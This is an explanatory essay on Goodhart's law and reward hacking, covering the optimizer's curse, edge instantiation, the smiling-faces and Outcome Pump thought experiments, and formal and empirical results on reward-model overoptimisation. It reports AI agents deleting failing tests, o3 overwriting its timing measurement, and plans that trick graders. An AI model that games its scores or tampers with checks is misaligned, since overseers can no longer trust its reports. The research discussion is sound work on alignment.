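According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. It does little harm in Garrabrant's normal-distribution case. The example of the AI that covers the world in tiny smiling faces suggests that the curse needs a proxy with many peaks, the highest of which is far from the one people wanted. Making people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual, so a world with high V scores fairly well on U, but the world of tiny faces has the highest U of all and almost no V.

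### Is this already a solved problem?

Some critics reply that statisticians dealt with the selection effect long ago. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that shrinking the estimates can reduce the total error when several quantities are estimated at once. Smith and Winkler described a Bayesian correction along with the optimizer's curse. It starts from a *prior*, a belief about how good such options usually are, and pulls each estimate towards it, most strongly where the estimate is least certain.

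The rule works well on Arbital's ten actions. If actions of this kind are usually worth about $0, with a standard deviation of $20, the rule multiplies each estimate by 20² / (20² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of that estimate's error. The highest estimate among the losing actions is about $96 on average, which shrinks to less than $4. The highest estimate among the good actions stays at about $12, so the agent chooses that action. In the timing example, the rule halves every score. This removes the disappointment, since the agent now expects 2.29 instead of 4.58, but the ranking doesn't change, so the agent picks the same version as before.

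Yudkowsky answers that the correction assumes a sound prior and sound estimates of the error. If the agent records the uncertainty in its estimate of one losing action's value as $5 when it is really $100, the correction hardly shrinks that estimate, and the agent will pick the action more than a third of the time. If a larger search includes ten such mistakes, the agent will pick one of them about 99 percent of the time. A wide search can therefore exploit errors in the correction just as it exploited errors in the estimates.

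The correction also accounts only for the agent's uncertainty about its target, and the target itself may be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is cautious and treats human protests as useful information. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain of what the definition implies, and concludes that it should give everyone heroin. Because its estimate is now exact, the correction no longer shrinks it, and the AI learns nothing more from human protests.

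A more pessimistic rule, such as subtracting several standard deviations from every estimate, would keep an agent away from options whose value is very uncertain. But Yudkowsky suspects that a margin wide enough to cover every real mistake would stop the AI from acting at all, or would hinder it so much that its programmers would make exceptions for cases that seemed safe.

The critics are right about the regressional case, where the correction can prevent a perverse choice. Their argument is weaker for causal failures, because an agent that deletes a test can predict with complete accuracy that the test run will show no failures.

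### Which kinds of salience does the law explain?

Goodhart's law is most useful when a route stands out because it scores highest. The regressional mechanism explains why the top score is usually partly luck, and the extremal mechanism explains how a bad solution, such as Feldt's brakes, can get the top score. The causal mechanism better explains o3's overwritten timing, where the score was high because the program had interfered with the measurement.

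Goodhart's law only partly explains cases where the context makes a route stand out. If an agent can open and edit the script that grades it, the causal and adversarial mechanisms explain why a good grade may not be evidence of good work, but not why seeing the script would make an agent more likely to tamper with it.

Goodhart's law fits poorly when the agent takes the first route it finds. All four mechanisms describe what happens under optimisation pressure, and an agent that stops at its first success has applied very little. Pressure towards a higher score also cannot explain why the agent deletes the test instead of repairing the code when both score the same. Training may have applied the pressure earlier by rewarding similar deletions, but then the explanation depends on what the agent tried first during training.

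Goodhart was also describing a regularity that people had observed before they relied on it. In CoastRunners, the researchers had only assumed that the score would reflect racing, so their proxy may have been poor from the start. The law also doesn't cover goal misgeneralisation, because the reward in those cases is correct.

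## Why is the best-scoring solution often an extreme one?

When a search leaves the familiar range, a bad solution can get the top score, as happened with Feldt's braking software. But this doesn't explain why a search would go past ordinary solutions, which usually score fairly well too. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a hypothesis on Arbital called *edge instantiation*, which says that for most goals people could write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions, where it looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. The hypothesis is about very capable AI systems, and he expected the problem to be much milder in weak ones.

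Edge instantiation is narrower than *perverse instantiation*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates what the people who stated it meant. It covers only the cases where ranking solutions by score leads to an extreme choice. Deleting a failing test roughly fits Bostrom's description, but it isn't edge instantiation because it isn't extreme.

The central point comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed, when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

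1. The agent ranks possible solutions by a score and takes the highest.
2. The score omits something that people value.
3. The omitted thing trades off against the score, so giving some of it up raises the score.
4. The agent searches widely enough to find solutions that make this trade.
5. The top-scoring solution therefore gives up as much of the omitted thing as it can.

Russell wrote "often" rather than "always" because of this trade-off. An agent that fixes a prime checker gains nothing by repainting the developer's office, even though its score doesn't penalize repainting.

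Arbital lists two further assumptions. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a capable agent can pursue almost any goal, so being capable doesn't by itself make it pursue what people meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the score would include everything people value, and the best-scoring solution would be the one they want.

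### A budget shared between two goods

Suppose people value two goods, in amounts a and b, and the true value of any combination is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The goods share a budget, so a + b can't exceed 10. The proxy is √a, which leaves out b.

The agent starts with one unit of each good, for a true value of 2. It uses the remaining budget to raise a to 9, leaving b at 1. The proxy rises from 1 to 3 and true value from 2 to 4, so an observer would conclude that the proxy works well. With the budget spent, the agent can get more of a only by giving up b. When it exchanges the last unit of b for one more of a, reaching a = 10 and b = 0, the proxy rises by 0.16 and true value falls from 4 to 3.16.

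The agent makes this exchange because its score rises by 0.16 and doesn't include the loss. The best combination is five units of each, with a true value of 4.47. Changing the scale of the proxy wouldn't help, since any score that rises with a and doesn't depend on b is highest when a is as large as possible.

Even at that corner, true value is higher than its starting value of 2. The damage depends partly on how much the score leaves out. If ten goods share the budget and each starts with one unit, true value starts at 10. An agent scored on only one of them moves all ten units to that good, and true value falls to 3.16.

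### Smiling faces

The researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. He hoped this goal would lead them to make people happy. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that covers the world in tiny smiling faces.

The omitted variable here is size. The score is the number of smiles, so an AI with a fixed amount of material can score higher by making each one smaller. Shrinking a solid face from 15 centimetres across to one micrometre cuts the material it needs by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵. An AI that maximises the number of faces will therefore make each one as small as it can, which is too small for the face to belong to a person.

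Arbital contrasts this with ordinary ambiguity. An AI that picked at random from the many things that could count as a smile might surprise its designers, but not in any particular direction, whereas maximising the number of smiles always pushes their size to the lower limit. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a real example of an extreme solution, a lens 20 metres thick, which was possible because the formal requirements did not restrict thickness.

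The AI also needs enough power to reach the extreme solution. A weak AI that could produce smiles only by pleasing people would appear to work exactly as Hibbard hoped. According to Arbital, the same AI could switch to tiny faces once it became able to make them, so its early good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

### How wide does the search have to be?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a wish-granting device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine, and its user sets how likely time is to reset after each outcome. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. The device doesn't understand English, so you point it at a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and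 throws her body high into the air.

The score measured distance and ignored whether she survived. An explosion can move her body further and faster than a firefighter can, so distance trades off against her survival. The device can select any future that physics allows, so its search is as wide as possible.

Yudkowsky argues that people make this omission because they never consider the plans they would rate as terrible, so they don't think to rule them out. In his example, some early biologists claimed that if nature selected groups for small population size, individuals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed this selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists hadn't predicted this because they had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves.

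Yudkowsky concludes from the burning building example that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. In a note added in May 2024, he says his point was about how much a wish must contain, not that a superintelligence couldn't understand human values.

The conclusion depends heavily on how strongly the device favours greater distance. In Yudkowsky's simpler example, the device resets with a probability of 99 percent if a coin lands heads and 1 percent if it lands tails, which changes the odds of tails from even to 99 to 1. Suppose a rescue was originally a million times more likely than an explosion that would throw your mother clear. If the device favoured the explosion by only 99 to 1, the rescue would still be about 10,000 times more likely. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the device favours it by more than a million to one.

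A device that always delivered the greatest possible distance would do so however unlikely that outcome was at the start. Yudkowsky doesn't specify how steeply the reset probability falls with distance, so the story supports the argument as it applies to a strong maximiser but doesn't show what a weaker one would do.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the shared-budget reasoning into a general result. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A physical constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

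The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Like true utility, the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. The robot then changes the world gradually, raising the proxy to its highest possible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process wouldn't have finished.

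Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad, since the floor might be quite acceptable. Their second theorem identifies when it must be bad. For any given level of true utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility to that level or below if the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every route the robot might take if and only if one condition on the human's preferences and the physical constraint is met.

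The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a *compact* set, which here means closed and limited in extent. Roughly, if you change the world enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.

Suppose b in the two-good example can go below zero, as a bank balance can, and each unit of debt frees one more unit for a but subtracts 1 from true value. At a = 100 and b = −90, the proxy has risen to 10 and true value has fallen to −80. Further borrowing lowers true value without limit, because each extra unit of a adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of debt still subtracts 1. But if true value were a + b, each unit of debt would add 1 through a and subtract 1 through b. True value would stay at 10 however much the agent borrowed, and the theorem would not apply.

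Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. Each attribute must add less and less utility for the room it takes up, with the gain eventually approaching zero. Many things people value seem to behave this way.

An agent can keep gaining from making an omitted attribute worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the recommender starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so true utility is 16. If its proxy includes only revenue and engagement, it may pass through 5 for each attribute, where true utility is 20. But it ends with about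 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, so true utility falls to about 14.14.

This is worse than the start, but the loss is limited. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing well-being below zero would use up room again, so the recommender gains nothing by doing so. The constraint therefore meets the theorem's assumptions only while the attributes are positive. The theorem is good evidence that strong optimisation neglects whatever a score omits, but whether that neglect is catastrophic depends on how low the omitted things can go and whether the agent still gains by lowering them.

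Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried removing assumptions, and found that any increase in the proxy also increases true utility if the robot keeps every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting level and the proxy matches true utility in the attributes it includes. But they concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

They then let the human switch the robot off or replace its proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The guarantee is stronger if the robot never wastes resources and moves slowly enough for the human to react. The human can then give it a proxy made of the attributes that matter most at that moment, and change the proxy as the world changes.

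### Does the score have to leave anything out?

Katja Grace disputes the premise that an AI's values would leave out something important. Yudkowsky illustrates the fragility of value with an AI whose values omit the dislike of boredom, which might produce a future that endlessly repeats one perfect moment. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that a human face is fragile in the same way, since it looks wrong without a nose, yet image models trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face or an adult writing down human values from memory makes that kind of mistake, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors.

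The shared budget example gives her some support. If the proxy gives b half its proper weight, the agent chooses a = 8 and b = 2, for a true value of 4.24, or about 95 percent of the best possible. When the proxy omits b, the agent gets only about 71 percent. A learned score that undervalues something can therefore do much better than one that leaves it out.

Grace also points out that values differ between people, and may differ for the same person depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than a stranger in charge of the future. She concludes that showing an AI's values will be imperfect isn't enough, because the size of the error is what matters.

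If a learned score is never wrong by more than e for any outcome, the top-scoring outcome is at most 2e worse than the truly best one, because the score might overrate the first by e and underrate the second by e. This limit holds however hard the agent searches.

Training examples keep errors small in the situations they cover, but not necessarily everywhere, and a search for the highest score may lead outside those situations. An image model that generates faces produces typical ones because it imitates its examples. Searching for the image that a face recogniser scores highest can instead produce a pattern that no person would call a face. Imitation is also little help when people want an AI to do better than any human, since there are no examples of that to copy.

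Hibbard's proposal shows how a learned score can omit something completely, despite plenty of data. A photograph of a face may not show whether the face is 15 centimetres wide or a micrometre wide, so a recogniser trained on photographs may learn nothing about size, even if nobody forgot that size matters. Faces are also easy to label, because people recognise them almost perfectly. But people can approve of a plan that is actually awful, and a score trained on their approval will learn the mistake.

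*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal case in which a small misplaced reward keeps an agent from reaching its goal. The agent can stay at an intermediate position that is useful only as a step towards the goal, or move on and collect a large reward, M, after which it must spend a very long time in a third state. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends at the intermediate position. If a trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps in all, repeating the trip earns about M/1,000 per step, a fiftieth of what the agent gets by staying put, so it stays and never reaches the goal.

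This is consistent with the guarantee. An error of M/20 is small compared with M, but it is 50 times the average reward that the best policy earns. So how small the error must be depends on what the agent could achieve without it, and the people collecting training data may not know that.

Grace's objection defeats the version of the argument in which designers write a list of values and forget one. It is weaker against the version in which a strong search optimizes a learned score, because image models' success at producing good faces is little evidence of how the score errs far from the examples it was learned from.

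### Does the agent rank plans by a score?

Alex Turner objects to the premise that the agent ranks solutions by a score at all. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers an AI whose plans are graded by how many diamonds an extremely smart person would expect each plan to produce. If the AI cares only about the grade, he argues, it doesn't care about diamonds. A plan that tricks the person into expecting a trillion diamonds gets a higher grade than an honest plan that makes a million. The AI therefore has a reason to look for errors in the person's judgement, and Turner thinks it would be extremely hard to build a grader that could withstand this.

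Turner agrees that maximising a grade leads to strange results. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks a useful AI needn't do it, and he finds it easy to describe plausible ways that training could succeed without a grader that resists every trick. Human motivation suggests how this might work. Someone who wants a good friend doesn't search for the person who would trigger the strongest possible feeling of friendship, and a scheme to trigger that feeling by other means wouldn't appeal to them, because they want an actual friend.

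Grace also argues that a system can be good at reaching a goal without maximising anything. She imagines a household robot built from an enormous number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably but would not tend to find new and strange ways to do so. She adds that if maximisers are dangerous to use, customers have a reason to prefer systems that optimise less strongly, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

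One answer to Turner is that an agent that values diamonds still has to choose between plans, so it needs some internal way of judging which plan is better. If that judgement contains an error, the agent may regard a plan that its designers would see as exploiting a flaw as a clever idea, and it would then have no reason to avoid it.

Grace's tidying robot may need only reflexes, because people already know how to tidy. But a system meant to achieve something nobody has managed will have to find a route nobody has taken, and some of the available routes will be harmful.

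The process that creates an agent can also rank candidates by score. The evolved lens designs and Sims's tall creatures didn't compare plans, but an evolutionary algorithm scored the designs and creatures and copied the best ones. Turner's objection is therefore strongest against the idea of an AI that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest grade. It does not rule out extreme results when developers search over designs or select among trained agents by score.

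### Is it enough to limit the goal?

The most natural objection is that the examples all use open-ended goals, such as more smiles or more distance. Arbital tests this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the story of a magical helper that keeps fetching water until it floods the workshop. In the first version, an AI must fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water touching the inside. Its designers wanted about four buckets, but 4,000 buckets score higher, so the AI floods the room.

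The designers could instead use a yes-or-no goal that gives 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water then adds nothing to the score by itself. But the AI can't be certain of success, because it might malfunction or somebody might remove some water. It calculates that four buckets give a 99.9 percent chance of a full cauldron, and that building many copies of itself to refill the cauldron repeatedly would raise this to 99.99 percent. The second plan has the higher expected score, so the AI chooses it and floods the room again.

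An AI that maximises its chance of completing a goal therefore still has an incentive to go to extremes, even if the goal can be completed. An AI that accepts any plan with a good enough chance of success would behave differently, though according to Arbital that approach has problems too.

The yes-or-no goal, however, gives the AI only a very weak incentive to flood the room, because the flood raises its expected score by just 0.0009. If the score subtracted even 0.001 for a wet floor, the AI would stop at four buckets. In the first version, a penalty that small would make no difference against thousands of extra buckets. A limited goal makes small, imperfect protections more effective, but they have to cover whatever the AI might damage.

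Grace suggests limiting goals in time. Someone who wants above all to win their current timed chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources to play better chess. An AI with equally short-term goals would have little reason to start by taking over the world, unless it could carry out the whole plan quickly. But a time limit excludes only slow solutions. It wouldn't have ruled out the gas main explosion, which moved your mother out of the building in seconds.

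## When does more optimisation make the result worse?

Searching harder for a high proxy score can keep improving the result, stop improving it, or make it worse. Which of these happens depends largely on how big the proxy's errors can get and which options have them.

Suppose an agent compares a number of plans and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. The plans' true values follow the standard normal distribution, and for almost every plan the proxy score equals the true value. But one plan in 1,000 is overrated. These plans have an average true value of 0, but their proxy scores are far above all the rest. If the agent finds an overrated plan, it will always choose one.

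With 100 plans, the chance that none is overrated is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. In that case the agent gets the best plan, which is worth 2.51 on average. Otherwise it gets an overrated plan worth 0, so the expected true value is about 2.3. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of plans. The last column shows the results when overrated plans are harmful, with a true value of −10 instead of 0.

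| Plans compared | Chance of an overrated plan | Expected true value if overrated plans are worth 0 | Expected true value if they are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | −5.1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 | −9.9 |

If the overrated plans are worth 0, the agent gets the best result when it chooses from around 135 plans. Beyond that, the growing risk of including an overrated plan outweighs the gain from having more good plans to choose from. With 5,000 plans, the agent does about as well as it would by picking at random, even though its proxy is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000.

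The last two columns illustrate two versions of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The strong version can leave people much worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

### How rare are large errors?

In the earlier example of the timed prime-checking functions, more searching always helped, because on average half of any high score was real.

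Suppose instead that true value and error follow exponential distributions with means of 0.5 and 1, so that each extra unit of true value makes a plan about 7.4 times rarer and each extra unit of error makes it about 2.7 times rarer. A plan with a proxy score of 10 then has an expected true value of about 1, and so does a plan with a score of 100. Searching for higher scores raises the average true value from 0.5 to about 1, but any further rise in the score is error.

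With the heavy-tailed errors mentioned earlier, the gain can disappear altogether. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of one larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that chance is 1/x³, for example, an error twice as large is only eight times rarer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the gain disappears when the proxy is the sum of the true value and an independent heavy-tailed error, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the cut-off score rises, the average true value of the plans above it returns to the average of all plans, because a plan with an enormous score is then most likely an ordinary plan with an enormous error.

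They also proved the opposite result for errors that become rare faster than any exponential. If the true value has no upper limit, its average above the cut-off also grows without limit as the cut-off rises. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe to optimise very hard if its errors are thin-tailed in this way and independent of the true value.

### Does it help to keep the agent close to its starting point?

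Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, and it is most reliable for answers like those in its training data. Developers therefore usually subtract from its score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model.

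If the starting model gives an answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

Kwa and colleagues' main theorem is that this penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model writes an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model could write such answers with probability 5/t and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average reward by at least 5 whatever t is, because the answers become rarer only as fast as their rewards grow. Meanwhile, the KL divergence from the starting model falls from about 0.07 at t = 1,000 to about 0.00014 at t = 1,000,000. The trained model can therefore gain reward with almost no penalty by answering normally nearly every time and very occasionally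 giving an answer whose reward is far higher than it deserves.

If the rewards followed a normal distribution instead, the same change with t = 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 2,500, because the starting model would practically never write such an answer.

The theorem shows that such a trained model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence fixed, because the model can then raise its reward by making its rare overrated answers more extreme, and training does little to keep its other answers good.

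They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, then searched directly for high-scoring ones. Most of the rewards looked roughly normal, although one test was ambiguous. The search found nothing worth exploiting, since using its best sequence 1 percent of the time would have added only 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

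Optimising a proxy can fail even when its errors are thin-tailed, if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact except for plans with a true value between −1 and 1, which have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value. But a very high score almost always belongs to a plan in that range, because a large error is more common than a plan that is really that good. Selecting even harder therefore still almost always yields a plan worth no more than 1.

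### How does the true score change in language models?

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

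They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* selection, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was

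- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for RL

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The constant α sets how much the true score gains at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. Since the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers to reach. Best-of-n is a weak form of optimisation because each further step away from the starting model takes far more answers than the last. RL can move much further, since each training step starts from where the previous one ended.

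Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later and more gradually. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 was hardly better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

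The size of the language model that wrote the answers had little effect on the point at which more optimisation made them worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

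The gold score would not have fallen if the errors had been independent and normal, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, such as a reward model that keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues, whose reward models appeared to have thin tails, suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. The two explanations are compatible, since an answer that is far too long is both overrated and worse than a shorter one.

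The experiment uses the gold model's score as the truth, so it leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they want. For example, a gold model trained on the judgments of the people watching the camera would have given a high score to the simulated hand that only appeared to hold the ball.

### Have later studies confirmed the curves?

The fall also occurs with direct alignment methods, which train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these methods well. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and a fall is stronger than the evidence for one exact formula.

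Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

The log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any other answer. In the model, where the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the agent can't do better on average than the best of those 2M answers. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If every answer in the data is relevant to the question, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

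They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0 percent, a difference too small to show which is the better fit. When the researchers made the comparisons noisy, log M fitted slightly better. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. In all the fits, more data raises the peak, but with quickly diminishing returns.

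This work supports Gao and colleagues' finding that the true score at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Its theorem limits how far that growth can go with a given amount of data, but does not replace their account of the later fall in the score, because it is about the best possible result. Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the judge, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual RL training to future work.

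Developers can also apply best-of-n to a finished model each time someone asks it a question. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which increasing this kind of selection must eventually lower the true reward, so stopping training doesn't remove the problem.

Selection may also involve a second proxy. A developer might first discard every answer that a safety model rejects and then pick the remaining answer with the highest reward. According to *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), this can amplify the safety model's mistakes. If one accepted answer in 1,000 is unsafe, and the reward model scores unsafe answers above all others, the highest-scoring of 1,000 accepted answers is unsafe 63 percent of the time. This is the same problem as with the overrated plan. The safety model still seems accurate to anyone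 who checks a random sample of the answers it accepts.

### Is any imperfect proxy safe?

One could require that improving a proxy's score never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues made this idea precise using *policies*, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation. They call two reward functions *hackable* over a set of policies if the functions rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

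In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two rooms is truly better. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any plan that scores higher than another on this proxy is truly worth at least as much.

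The second proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic with 60 percent probability and never cleans any other room, its expected proxy score and expected true reward are both 0.6. If it cleans the attic with 50 percent probability and always cleans the kitchen, its expected proxy score falls to 0.5 but its expected true reward rises to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly always the case. When all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. When two such sums both vary and rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower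 the other. The same holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only those that hardly ever act at random.

This result is much weaker than a proof that every imperfect proxy is dangerous. The definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true value about which of two policies is better, however small it is and whether or not training would lead from one policy to the other. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy score and a high true value, which is enough to make the proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry about this. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the second proxy cleans two rooms, which is a decent result. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

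*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition must distinguish reasonable proxies from reward functions that were never related to the goal, and must set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. The cleaning robot would pass this test if the level were two clean rooms.

The theorem also doesn't cover finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every such list has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided the policies on it don't all behave alike. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the repaired proxy. This guarantee is modest, but it covers what a developer may care about most, whether the optimised agent is worse than the reference.

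### Why does the true reward rise before it falls?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall by following the route that training takes, which hackability does not describe. The paper treats each policy as a point in a space, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which that reward grows fastest.

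For example, an agent has ten hours to divide between two jobs, with a hours going to the first and b hours to the second. The true reward is a + 2b, but the proxy is 3a + 2b, which overrates the first job. The agent starts with a and b at zero and always changes them in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

It therefore adds three hours of the first job for every two of the second. By the time the ten hours run out, at a = 6 and b = 4, the true reward has also risen, from 0 to 14. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving hours from the second job to the first. Each hour it moves adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward. When all ten hours are on the first job, the proxy has risen from 26 to 30 and the true reward has fallen from 14 to 10.

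This proxy includes both jobs but weights them wrongly, whereas the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared-budget theorem leaves something out. The limit on hours still makes the agent shift time between the jobs in the wrong direction.

A limit doesn't always make the true reward fall. If the proxy were 2a + 3b, the agent would run out of hours at a = 4 and b = 6, with a true reward of 16. It would then move hours to the second job and finish at 20, the best possible result. The difference comes from the angle between the arrows for the true reward and the proxy, which is about 30 degrees for the first proxy but only about 7 for the second. The smaller the angle, the less likely a limit is to turn the agent in a direction that lowers the true reward. In a realistic problem, the agent runs into many limits one after another, and the true reward could start falling at any turn.

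The proxy also grows more slowly after each turn, which can serve as a warning. Karwowski and colleagues proved that designers who know the angle is at most θ can avoid any fall in the true reward by stopping once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest rate. In the example, the gain drops to about 20 percent of the steepest rate when the hours run out. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 50 percent, so the agent stops there, at the best point on its route, with a true reward of 14.

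But designers who know only that the angle is at most 30 degrees would also stop the agent with the better proxy, so that agent would finish with 16 instead of 20. The rule has to be safe for every true reward that the angle allows, so it often gives up real gains.

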